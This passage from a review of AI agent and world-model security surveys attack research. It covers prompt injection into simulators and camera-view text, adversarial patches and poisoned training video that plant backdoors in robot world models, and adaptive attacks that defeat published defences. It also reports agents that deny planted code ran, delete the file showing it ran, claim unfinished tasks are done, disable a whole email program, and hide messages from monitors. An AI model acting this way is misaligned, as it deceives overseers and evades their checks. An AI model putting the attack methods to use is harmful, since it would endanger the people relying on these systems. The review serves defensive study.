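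Both models were also poor at estimating running time. The experimenters reran the scripts that test this with a one-hour limit, and 21% still didn't finish. The models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, and Qwen did so for 19%.

CWM had no official prompt for simulating a terminal, so the experimenters gave it Qwen's, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The comparison is better evidence that both models fail than of how much worse CWM is.

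### Errors that better training can't remove

Imgrund and colleagues regard four of the seven causes as fundamental, and one of these is running time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A world model that always predicted running times correctly would be such a program, so it cannot exist.

The benchmark tests an easier problem, whether a script will finish within 30 seconds. Running the script for 30 seconds gives the answer, but a world model has to predict it without running the script. In one example, Qwen gave the correct result of a famously slow calculation, 65,533, perhaps because it had memorised the answer, but the real script hadn't finished after an hour.

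Randomness is another fundamental cause of misprediction. In one script, three processes each send a letter at almost the same moment, and the operating system determines which arrives first. Qwen predicted XYZ, the letters' order in the script, but the sandbox produced YXZ. An attacker could write a script that does harm only if the letters arrive in an order the model is unlikely to predict.

The other two are missing knowledge of the computer's software and the changing state of the outside world. Both models predicted that a certain network connection was active, but the sandbox had no such connection. In another test, both models recognised a recently added option in a standard program, but the sandbox had an older version that didn't support it. The models needed to know which version was installed, so more up-to-date training would not have helped.

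These two causes are less fundamental than the limits on predicting running time or true randomness. No description of a computer can include everything, but an agent can fill any particular gap by checking. In the clean-up example, the agent could have listed the environment variables first.

The simulators can fail on very long outputs, misleading code and prompt injection. They inherit these weaknesses from LLMs, and developers could in principle repair them. When simulating a script that prints the same word a million times, Qwen produced 18,380 copies and never reached an exit code. Imgrund and colleagues describe world models as surprisingly robust to prompt injection and misleading code, perhaps because their training rewards simulation more than obedience. That description fits Qwen much better than CWM, which got the output wrong for 45% of the injection scripts and followed a planted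 comment in the paper's example.

### The recommended defences

The recommendations in *False Prophets* treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted. Some aim to improve the world model's predictions. Developers can tell it about the computer's operating system, software and workload, let it request more details, and train it on misleading scripts and injections.

The software around the agent can remove comments and unused code before the simulator reads a script. It can also replace unpredictable values with known ones, for example by generating a random number itself and inserting it into the script. The real run must then use the same number, or the prediction and the result may differ again.

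This can't fix a race between processes, because nobody knows in advance which will finish first. Here, Imgrund and colleagues suggest running the simulator several times and checking whether its predictions differ. Agreement would be weak evidence of safety, though, because several predictions could share the same mistake: Qwen repeatedly predicted that processes would finish in the order they were written.

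Limits on time, memory and tokens are more dependable because they work even when the prediction is wrong. But stopping a legitimate program halfway through can leave a computer in an unexpected state, and nobody can set the perfect limit for every program. The study didn't test any of these defences, so how much they would help is unknown.

### Robots that compare imagined futures

A programmer can often copy a computer's files into a sandbox, but can't make an exact copy of a busy kitchen for a robot to rehearse in. Many robot designers therefore use world models that predict future camera images or a compact numerical description of the scene. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces attacks on such models from their training data to the robot's sensors, predictions, actions and stored memories.

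They identify four ways to make a world model approve a dangerous movement. An attacker can:

- falsify the sensor data, so that the prediction starts from the wrong scene
- corrupt the predicted physics, or exploit conditions that the model predicts badly, such as unusual friction
- change the rules used to judge the predicted future
- make the model confident when it should be uncertain

Liu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a sticker near a glass door causes a robot's world model to miss the door. The model predicts a clear path and approves the movement, and the robot hits the glass. They call this a "predictive safety illusion". They propose measuring how often actions that a checker predicts to be safe turn out to be unsafe, but report that no public benchmark records the data needed. *False Prophets* doesn't measure this either, because its experiment has no approval step.

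An attacker may not need to make a prediction very inaccurate. A planning robot imagines several sequences of actions, scores each one and chooses the highest:

a* = arg max J(o, a)

An agent uses its current observation to predict a score for each possible sequence of actions, then chooses the sequence with the highest score. Suppose a drone scores three routes at 10, 9 and 2. If an attacker lowers the first score to 8, the drone takes the second route, even though the other two scores are unchanged. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a world model can pass its validation tests while misleading the system that relies on it.

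*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) disrupts these rankings with an image patch computed to lower the scores of the futures that the model would normally rate highest. The attacker knows the model's internal workings but doesn't change them. All the tests took place in simulation. The table shows how much of its normal score the system lost, compared with the effect of a random patch.

| World model and task | Random patch | TRAP patch |
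|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, running cheetah | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2, walking figure | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3, running cheetah | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3, walking figure | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3, the game Breakout | 97.1% | 98.8% |

TD-MPC2 compares possible futures each time it acts, while DreamerV3 uses imagined futures mainly to learn how to act. This may explain why the patch did more damage to TD-MPC2. The Breakout result is weak evidence about ranking, because a random patch did almost as much damage.

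The paper also reports attack success rates near 100% for most tasks, but these count even a small fall in score as a success. By that measure, random patches succeeded 44% to 65% of the time on five of the DreamerV3 tasks. The size of the fall is a better measure. It shows that the patch made the systems perform badly, but not that an attacker could choose what they did instead.

Whether an error grows as a model predicts further ahead depends on the model's design. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, measured an amplification factor of 2.26 in one type of model and 0.65 in another, where the disturbance shrank. Training on attacked examples reduced the effect in the first type by 59.5%.

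An attacker can also act before the robot is in use. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack by a supplier that sells video recordings of robots doing safe tasks. The supplier makes tiny changes to the frames so that a world model given the recordings generates new videos of dangerous behaviour. A developer who inspects the supplier's recordings would find nothing wrong, but could still train a robot on the dangerous videos.

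With vague instructions and a slightly unfamiliar camera position, the attacked world model generated a video of the robot putting a gun in a gift box in all 20 attempts, compared with 10% of attempts without an attack. For a bomb, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts. With specific instructions and a familiar camera position, the success rates fell to 10% for the gun and 5% for the bomb. The generated videos were too unrealistic for the experimenters to train a working robot model on.

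They did complete a simpler attack on a simulated navigation task. After they altered 5% of the starting scenes in a world model, a system trained in it worked normally until a particular trigger appeared, then moved in the attacker's chosen direction. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes another backdoor, which changes the futures a system predicts, but its developers haven't yet tested it on physical machines.

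### Does a simulator make an agent less safe?

The effect of a misprediction depends partly on what the agent would do without a prediction. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents that needed a favourable prediction before acting. The comparison used four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

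Requiring a favourable prediction raised the safety score on digital tasks for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three. The checks also increased token use about sixfold on digital tasks and threefold on household tasks.

A further test with Qwen3.5-27B replaced the predictions with other feedback, including the result of actually running the proposed action in a sandbox.

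| Feedback on digital tasks | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score, probably because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break the rules. Irrelevant content also improved safety, so some of the benefit of normal predictions may come from interrupting the agent and making it try again. An operator could mistake these safety gains for evidence that the agent predicts accurately.

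The sandbox was no safer than the simulator in this test. It showed the true result of each proposed action, but the agent could still break a rule later. However, the test did not include an attack on the predictor. An attacker would choose cases in which the simulator and the real computer differ, as in the clean-up example. A sandbox with the same settings as the agent's computer would have revealed that deletion, but one with different settings could have missed it too.

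Replacing a sandbox is therefore probably the most dangerous use of a simulator, but adding a simulator to an agent that has no sandbox can also create risks. The simulator costs money, holds a copy of the session's history, and may make the agent less careful. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that received a prediction of zero risk and acted without checking further.

If a simulator's approval can override or replace another check, such as a sandbox test or a person's decision, one wrong prediction can let a harmful action through. If the simulator can only block actions, an attacker who fools it gets no further than if it weren't there, provided that the agent and its operators are as careful as they would be without it. A delivery drone's operator can't test routes in an exact copy of the customer's garden and may have to rely on a simulator to compare them, but the flight controller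 can still reject a route that breaks its limits.

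## What happens when an attack crosses between software, machines and people?

A neighbour's false message that a customer has moved can lead a drone to deliver a parcel to the wrong address. The message may pass through the company's server, a language model, a flight controller and a supervisor who approves the flight. Each may check something sensible, such as the format of the message or the speed of the drone, without anyone checking whether the customer has moved. Engineers look for gaps like this by following the data from one part of the system to the next.

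### Trust boundaries and STRIDE

The usual method, threat modelling, begins with a data flow diagram, which shows the programs that process data, the stores that hold it, the outside people and services that exchange it with the system, and an arrow for each flow. Engineers then draw trust boundaries wherever data moves between parts with different permissions or owners. For the drone, one boundary lies between the public message line and the company's server, and another between the server and the aircraft. The receiving side needs to check data that crosses a boundary, because the sender may not have checked it.

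At each crossing, engineers work through a list of possible threats. A common list is STRIDE, an acronym for six types, which Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure human oversight of AI*, define roughly as follows:

- **Spoofing** is acting under a false identity, for example by logging in with a supervisor's stolen password.
- **Tampering** is altering data or a program, such as the drone's notes.
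- **Repudiation** is doing something forbidden that nobody can trace, because the system keeps poor records.
- **Information disclosure** is reading data without permission.
- **Denial of service** is stopping legitimate users from using the system.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers that the system's owner never granted.

### Six crossings in one robot

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied STRIDE to the design of a ground robot that takes orders in ordinary language. A nearby computer, the edge server, runs five programs:

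- The user interface accepts tasks from an operator.
- The vision encoder turns camera pictures and sensor data into a description of the scene.
- The prompt builder combines the task and the description with stored context and safety rules.
- The LLM interaction manager sends the result to a commercial LLM in the cloud and receives a plan.
- The orchestrator turns the plan into commands for the robot.

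One trust boundary surrounds the edge server and another surrounds the robot. The LLM is outside both, and the analysis treats it as an untrusted adviser. Data crosses the boundaries in six places, and the table gives an example of a threat at each.

| Crossing | Example of a threat | STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | An attacker alters status messages to hide unsafe behaviour | Tampering |
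| Edge server and cloud LLM | A fake LLM service returns the attacker's plans | Spoofing |
| External camera and edge server | A malformed picture exploits a software flaw and runs the attacker's code | Elevation of privilege |
| Outside information services and the planning system | The LLM sends details of the mission to the attacker's server | Information disclosure |
| Edge server and robot | An attacker jams the radio link, and the robot may keep repeating its last action | Denial of service |
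| Robot and its surroundings | False satellite signals give the robot the wrong position | Tampering |

Repudiation is a threat at all six crossings because no part of the design keeps tamper-evident records. After an accident, investigators couldn't tell whether the cause was an operator's order, the LLM's plan, a false sensor reading or interference on the network.

Different kinds of attack can also travel over the same connection. The robot's radio link can carry commands altered by an intruder, manipulated sensor data and words from a sign in front of the robot. A network specialist and an LLM specialist who each examined only their own kind of threat could both miss how these attacks combine.

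### Three routes from entry to movement

Nagaraja and colleagues then traced three attacks from entry to a dangerous movement. The first starts with a harmful instruction from a malicious operator or someone using an operator's account.

| Step | Missing check |
|---|---|
| The user interface accepts the instruction | It checks the format but can't judge the intent |
| The prompt builder adds the instruction to the safety rules and the scene description | Nothing makes the rules override the instruction |
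| The cloud LLM writes an unsafe plan | The model's own training is the only safeguard |
| The LLM interaction manager passes the plan on | It doesn't examine what the plan would do |
| The orchestrator turns the plan into commands | It doesn't compare speeds and destinations with safe limits, or actions with the mission |
| The robot moves | Nothing independent of the LLM has judged the plan |

In the second attack, someone places written instructions in view of the external camera. The vision encoder includes their meaning in its description of the scene, and nothing marks them as a stranger's words. The prompt builder adds the description to the prompt without checking it for instructions. The LLM can then follow them, and its plan reaches the robot through the same unguarded steps as before.

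In the third attack, the cloud LLM consults an outside information service while writing the plan. An attacker has compromised the service, which returns a note that a new site policy suspends obstacle avoidance in this zone. Nobody checks whether the service has the authority to change site policy. The exchange happens on the LLM provider's computers, so the edge server has no record of it and can't inspect the note. The server receives only the plan, which it again passes on unchecked. If any of the three attacks also gets text into the server's stored context, it can affect later missions without further action by the attacker.

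Nagaraja and colleagues analysed these routes in a design and didn't attack a working robot, but they based each route on published attacks. All three routes pass through the orchestrator, so a check there could stop an attack without identifying how it entered. However, the Blindfold tests showed that limits on speed and position would catch only some harmful plans.

### What was at fault?

Ma and colleagues consider three explanations for failures in LLM-run machines, and favour the third. The fault may lie in the LLM, which can follow strangers' instructions or plan badly. It may lie in the conventional control system, meaning the sensors, feedback loops, motors and clocks. Or it may come from a mismatch between the two that arises only when engineers join them.

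The false site policy succeeds partly through a fault in the LLM, which accepts the note as true. But the note, like CHAI's landing sign, is a statement rather than a command, and real sites change their policies. To reject the note, the model would need evidence about who may set the rules.

The control explanation fits less well, because the robot moves exactly as commanded. Nobody has falsified a sensor reading, disturbed a feedback loop, taken over a motor or delayed a signal. An engineer could fairly object that no planner should be able to turn off obstacle avoidance. A separate emergency stop might prevent the collision, even though the controls didn't cause the false belief.

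Ma and colleagues describe the mismatch as three choices, each of which depends on the one before:

g* ∈ arg max U(g | x)

τ* ∈ arg min J₁(τ | g*, ŝ)

u* ∈ arg min J₂(u | τ*, ŝ)

The LLM chooses the goal g that best fits the instruction and context x. Given that goal and the machine's estimated state ŝ, a planner chooses the path τ that minimises its objective function. The controller chooses the motor commands u that best follow the path. Each choice can be optimal by its own measure and still contribute to an unsafe movement, because each stage passes on its decision without the reasons for it. In the example, the controller receives a path across the zone but not the doubtful note that made the path seem acceptable.

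This explains how the attack can succeed when every program works as designed. But "mismatch" could describe almost any failure in a machine with several parts, and Ma and colleagues don't count how many failures have each cause. Cases without an attacker are better evidence for the mismatch explanation. In one of their examples, a robot is told to grasp a fragile glass quickly, but the movement needs more acceleration than friction allows, so the glass slips even though the model understood the request and the arm worked. The false site policy is weaker evidence, because either a more sceptical LLM or a separate emergency stop might have prevented the harm.

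### When a person approves the action

A person who approves each action could provide the independent check that all three routes lacked. But that person often sees only the agent's account of what it has done or plans to do, which may be wrong.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested programming agents with a planted file that had the same name as a software library, so that a program would load the file by mistake. In 62 trials the agent triggered the planted code. It mentioned the security problem in its final report in only 13 of them, and in three of those 13 reports it denied that the code had run. Independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those three trials. Inspecting the files afterwards could also mislead a supervisor. In one trial GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the file that showed the code had run, and in another it overwrote that file with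 a summary of its task.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in a two-week trial. They gave six agents lasting memory, email accounts and control of virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to use and try to break them. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its computer showed otherwise. In one case, an agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

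These errors can deceive a supervisor even when nobody intends them to, but an attacker could also try to cause them deliberately. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that a well-written summary can make a reviewer overlook missing evidence, and that an attacker can exploit the fatigue of approving many small changes. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) raises a related problem, that people who review agents' skills one at a time may miss a harmful combination because no single skill reveals it.

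An attacker can also influence what a person asks for. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes a vehicle's AI subtly changing a passenger's preferences. The resulting driving plan may pass the system's review because it matches what the passenger now says they want. Even an alert and well-informed person may not be able to prevent an attack. Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, found that approving one action could release a different one in some agent products. Developers can fix this flaw by tying each approval to the exact action.

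Ditz and colleagues applied STRIDE to human oversight. An effective overseer must understand the system, be able to intervene, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. An attacker can undermine each of these conditions. Hidden changes to the model make it harder to understand, a flood of network traffic can cut off a remote overseer, threats can take away the overseer's control over their own actions, and a bribe can change what they want. If the company adds a supervisor to the drone, it must therefore also protect that person, their login and their network connection.

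### When safe agents form an unsafe system

The delivery company might use one agent to read customers' notes and another to post public updates. Neither can reveal on its own which houses are empty, because the first can't publish and the second can't see who is away. But if the agents exchange messages, that information can end up in a public update, where burglars can read it.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this can happen with a very small example. Let u₁ be the ability to read the notes, u₂ the ability to publish, and f the forbidden disclosure, which requires both. If cl(A) is everything that a set of abilities A makes possible, then:

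cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The two agents can reach f only by working together, so testing each one separately can't guarantee that the combination is safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He found that 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools included a step that needed more than one ability at once. Those were ordinary dependencies, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

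An agent can combine capabilities in many more ways as it gains skills, which are add-on packages for particular jobs. *Runaway Reaction* counts the sequences in which an agent can use these capabilities. If the agent uses each capability at most once, a skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: either one alone, or both in either order. Reviewing two such skills separately would cover eight sequences, but an agent with both skills and four different capabilities could follow 64. The separate reviews would miss the other 56, though most of these may be harmless.

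A defender with a complete list of abilities and their effects could compute what a combination of them can reach, but such a list is much harder to make for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. Agents may also hide their cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which LLMs concealed messages in ordinary text while equally capable models monitored them.

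Agents can pass on unsafe practices as well as information, as Shapira and colleagues saw during their trial. But some attacks failed. One agent refused to help forge an email, and in another case agents coordinated their response to a suspicious request.

### Observed and anticipated threats

The evidence for these threats ranges from live trials to reasoning about systems that barely exist yet.

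| Threat | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A typed instruction makes a robot move dangerously | Demonstrated on robots |
| Words in a camera's view redirect a machine | Demonstrated, including on a small robotic car |
| A compromised information service causes a dangerous movement | Anticipated as a complete attack, although indirect prompt injection is well established |
| An agent gives its user a false account of its work | Observed in a live laboratory trial and in controlled tests |
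| An attacker uses an agent to exhaust or mislead its supervisor | Mostly anticipated |
| Unsafe practices spread between agents | Observed in a live laboratory trial |
| Individually safe agents combine to do harm | Proved possible, but nobody knows how often it happens |
| One compromised robot corrupts a map that a whole fleet uses | Anticipated |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include threats that few people have yet seen, so that designers can prepare for them. That is reasonable while designs are still easy to change, but a long list of possible attacks is little help in deciding which defences to fund first.

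*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin and colleagues, calls attacks on groups of agents and on human supervisors "more theoretical" than the other attacks it describes, but The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". These statements can both be true, because an experiment may demonstrate one part of an attack that nobody has carried out in full. The paper's main evidence for attacks on supervisors is an incident report in which hidden text made AI summarisers present ransomware commands as instructions for fixing a problem. The incident shows how an agent can pass on dangerous advice, but not how often people would follow it.

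### Three ways to classify an attack

The division into cyber, physical and cognitive attacks records how an attack enters and whether it corrupts a belief. *AI Agent Traps* instead sorts attacks into six classes by their target:

- Content injection targets what an agent perceives.
- Semantic manipulation targets its reasoning.
- Cognitive state traps target its memory and learning.
- Behavioural control targets its actions.
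- Systemic traps target groups of agents.
- Human-in-the-loop traps target the supervisor.

*CATv.2.0*, a draft of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, has four layers that apply to people, AI systems and organisations. The structure layer covers the physical basis of thought or computation, and the cognitive layer covers how a person or machine interprets information. The network layer covers relationships and informal trust, and the policy layer covers formal rules.

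Three attacks are hard to classify as cyber, physical or cognitive: CHAI's sign describing a dangerous roof as safe, the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's memory, and a planted document that makes an agent write a misleading summary for its supervisor.

| Case | Three kinds of attack | AI Agent Traps | Cognitive Attack Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sign on a roof | Physical and cognitive | Semantic manipulation, although the classes were designed for digital content | Cognitive |
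| Instructions planted in memory | Cyber and cognitive | Cognitive state, then behavioural control | Cognitive, and network if the instructions pass as the user's own |
| Misleading summary | Cyber and cognitive | Human-in-the-loop | Cognitive and network, and policy if the rules demand too many approvals |

Classifying attacks as cyber, physical or cognitive helps a defender decide where to place the first checks and who should run them. But the memory attack and the misleading summary fall into the same category, although the first calls for controls on what an agent can store and the second calls for giving the supervisor better evidence.

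*AI Agent Traps* separates those two cases, so it is more useful to a developer choosing what to test in each part of an agent. Its classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave out attacks that don't work by misleading an agent. For example, using a stolen password to raise the drone's speed limit doesn't clearly fit any class.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy is most useful for drawing attention to causes outside the software. One of its examples is a ban on USB drives that leads employees to send files to outside email accounts. In the case of the misleading summary, a manager using it might ask whether the supervisor has too many actions to approve. The taxonomy is less useful for deciding what to change in a program. It also uses "cognitive attack" so broadly that the term includes lowering a chip's voltage to cause calculation errors, which it classes as an attack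 on structure.

A data flow diagram adds the order of events, which these categories don't include. For the misleading summary, it would show that everything the supervisor knows about the action comes from the agent requesting approval. The company could then send the supervisor a record of the proposed action from a program that the agent can't alter.

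## What would make a security claim about an LLM-based system scientific?

A supplier might offer the delivery company a filter for the drone's public message line and claim that it stops 99% of prompt injections. The meaning of that figure depends on how the filter was tested. The supplier may have tried a hundred old attacks once each, or paid skilled people to attack the filter for a month. The filter may also block attacks at that rate while rejecting most legitimate messages. If the claim were scientific, the company could work out what evidence would prove it wrong and then look for that evidence. Researchers have long disagreed about whether computer security can produce such claims.

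### The dispute over security science

The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether computer security could become a science. In *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010), JASON concluded that it already was one, though underdeveloped. People build computers and networks, so nature places few limits on what attackers can do, and JASON expected to find no laws like those of physics.

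Defences also weaken with age. Passwords on the original Unix had up to eight characters. The roughly 2⁵³ possibilities seemed like plenty, but by 2010, 1,000 processor cores could try them all in about three days. JASON concluded that nobody can definitively measure how secure a system is in general, because a measurement can't include attacks that nobody has seen yet.

JASON was most critical of the field's experiments. Researchers had no accepted way to report them so that others could repeat the work. The group's highest priority was a set of protocols requiring researchers to state each experiment's initial conditions, the threats it allowed and its security goals.

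Seven years later, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* argued that security researchers were still ignoring lessons that other sciences had learned. One is that a proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but only observation can show whether a real system satisfies them. For example, researchers proved that a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, was secure. Others then extracted protected information by watching how real SSH programs reported errors, which the proof had left out. A proof is still valuable because it narrows the doubt to its assumptions. Spera's proof about combinations of agents likewise shows what follows from a list of abilities, but not whether the list is complete.

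Some security claims are unscientific because no evidence could refute them. One example is the claim that the drone needs a filter against false address changes to be secure. Refuting it would require finding a secure drone without the filter, and nobody can observe that all future attacks on a drone will fail. The claim that the filter is enough to stop false address changes is testable, since one successful attack would refute it. Herley and van Oorschot also object that "this measure improves security" can't be refuted unless it names an outcome that someone can measure.

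As a result, people can always argue for adding a defence but can rarely show that one is unnecessary. In 1978 two researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, assuming this would push people towards random-looking strings. Organisations enforced the rule for decades while few people checked the assumption, which researchers eventually found to be false.

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, replied that this criticism relies on an outdated philosophy, in which science consists of logical statements that observations can refute. Palaeontologists can't rerun an extinction and meteorologists can't create a hurricane, but both still do science by making structured observations, which can include case studies as well as experiments. Spring and colleagues recommend looking for mechanisms instead of laws. A mechanism is the parts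 of a system and the interactions that together produce an effect, and knowing it shows where to intervene.

The SpAIware attack on ChatGPT shows what one case can teach. Rehberger did not need a success rate to show how a planted memory could leak later conversations. Anyone who understood the mechanism could also see that blocking the leak would not stop web pages from planting memories.

The two sides also disagree about terminology. JASON considered a common language one of the field's most important needs, whereas Spring and colleagues point out that even physicists in different specialities use different terms and translate between them. Spring and colleagues seem to be right, because researchers can compare studies of "cognitive attacks" without agreeing on a definition, provided each study states its own.

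The philosophical disagreement has limited practical importance for LLM defences, because Spring and colleagues accept many of Herley and van Oorschot's practical recommendations, including stating assumptions explicitly. A mechanism gives a reason to expect a defence to work, but the password rule had a plausible mechanism too, so the defence also needs a test that it could fail. A success rate without a mechanism gives little reason to expect the same result with a different model.

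### Six requirements for an LLM defence

The supplier could replace its 99% figure with a claim the company can test: "An attacker who knows how the filter works and can send 100 messages has less than a 5% chance of making the drone use a false address. The drone still accepts at least 98% of genuine address changes." A good test of such a claim meets six requirements.

| Requirement | What the supplier has to provide | How a claim can mislead without it |
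|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender trusts | A filter for public messages does nothing about a stolen supervisor's password |
| Stated property | The exact event that the defence should prevent | "Hijacked" could mean that an agent started on the attacker's goal or that it achieved it, and WASP's results for the two were far apart |
| Adaptive attack | A test by attackers who know the defence and try to defeat it | Old attacks may fail only because the developer prepared for them |
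| Cost to usefulness | How well the system still does its job | Robots that ignored false spoken warnings also ignored nearly all genuine hazards |
| Denominator | Whether a percentage counts messages, attackers or tasks | A 3% success rate per message can mean near-certain success for a persistent attacker |
| Replication | Enough detail for someone else to check the result | One batch of attacks may be unusually weak or strong |

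The threat model should also include attacks that unfold over time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up over several sessions. A low attack success rate on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence that the drone's notes are safe from gradual poisoning.

Replication can mean several things. Spring and colleagues use "repetition" for rerunning an experiment with the original materials and "replication" for rerunning it with newly made ones. "Reproduction" means recreating the spirit of the experiment in a similar setting, and "corroboration" means looking for the same result by a different method. An experimenter can also deliberately change one condition to see what happens.

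These checks can produce different results. In the study of rumours built from true posts, a newly written batch was much less convincing than the first, which rerunning the original posts could not have revealed. Spring and colleagues describe a similar problem with a password-strength meter. People chose better passwords with the meter in a laboratory, but it had no discernible effect in a longer field study of a low-value account. A filter that works on a benchmark could likewise fail on real messages from the delivery company's customers.

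### Why 100 failed attacks prove so little

Suppose the supplier tries 100 attacks and the filter stops them all. If each attack has an independent probability p of success, the chance that all 100 fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 2.95%. A true success rate near 3% is therefore still compatible with the perfect result, at 95% confidence. If the rate really is that high and an attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

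1 − (1 − 0.0295)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The 5% and the 95% come from the same calculation. Even if every attack in a test fails, the test can't rule out a success rate high enough that the same number of real attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. This is true for a test of any size, so a test has to include many more attempts than the attack it is meant to represent.

| Attacks in the test, all stopped | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance that 100 real attempts succeed at least once at that rate |
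|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

To support its claim that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 100 messages, the supplier would need about 5,840 test messages with no successes. It could instead count whole attacks, and 59 attackers who each sent 100 messages without succeeding would support the same claim. Counting attacks avoids assuming that one attacker's messages are independent, which they rarely are because people learn from their failures, but it still assumes that the 59 attackers are a fair sample of those the company will face.

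An average can also hide how a defence fails. Suppose two filters each let through 3% of test messages. The first gives every attack a 3% chance on each attempt, so repeating any attack 100 times will probably succeed. The second always stops 97 of 100 kinds of attack and never stops the other three. Repeating one kind of attack against it usually fails, but an attacker who tries different kinds will eventually find one that works, and it will then work on every drone with that filter. To tell the filters apart, the company needs to see results for each kind of attack and how they change with repeated attempts. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were useful because they gave success rates after one attempt and after 200.

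All these calculations assume that the test attacks resemble the real ones. Someone who has studied the filter will choose attacks it handles badly, and those may not be in the test. Adding thousands more old attacks would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

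The attacks used existing techniques that repeated a simple cycle of proposing attempts, scoring them and using the best to improve the next proposals. In some tests, a program used the model's internal calculations to choose changes. In others, an attacking LLM learned from its scores, or a search program saved promising attacks and had an LLM alter them. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

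Two of the defences change the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model doesn't lose track of it. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human attackers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

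Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, on the assumption that attacks work by distracting the model from it. The reminder does little to stop an attacker who presents the harmful action as a necessary part of the task, which helps explain why the defence failed. A test that used only distracting attacks would have appeared to support the developers' assumption because it left out attacks that could show it was wrong.

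These results refute the claim that any of the twelve defences is enough by itself, but they don't show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, and left the question of how many resources an attacker needs for later work. They tested the defences separately and on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't rank the defences or show how well a combination would work. A supplier could still claim that a filter increases the resources an attack needs, but it would have to measure the increase.

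Work in 2026 supports the case for adaptive testing. The attacks in the WASP benchmark had stopped working on recent models, but they worked again after Nikolić and colleagues rewrote them. Anyone who had kept using the original benchmark would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The field still has no agreed standard for such tests. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needed. Specifications for rigorous red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, so they could profit from the recommendation. The recommendation is still reasonable, given how badly the tests of these twelve defences misled their developers.

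Even a good adaptive test can refute a claim of protection but can't prove it, because a failed attack shows only that these attackers didn't succeed with this budget. A rule outside the model that prevents the drone from changing addresses at all can support a stronger claim, because that claim doesn't depend on recognising every attack.

### Can a score predict cognitive risk?

The requirements can also help a buyer judge a risk score. In *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, Aydin (2025) proposed scoring attacks on a model's reasoning from 0 to 10. CIA+TA stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus trust and autonomy. Trust here means justified confidence in the model's claims, and autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they use the model.

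Aydin drew the scores from 12,180 trials on seven models, covering seven categories of weakness. Each score starts with a raw value:

raw risk = E × I × κ

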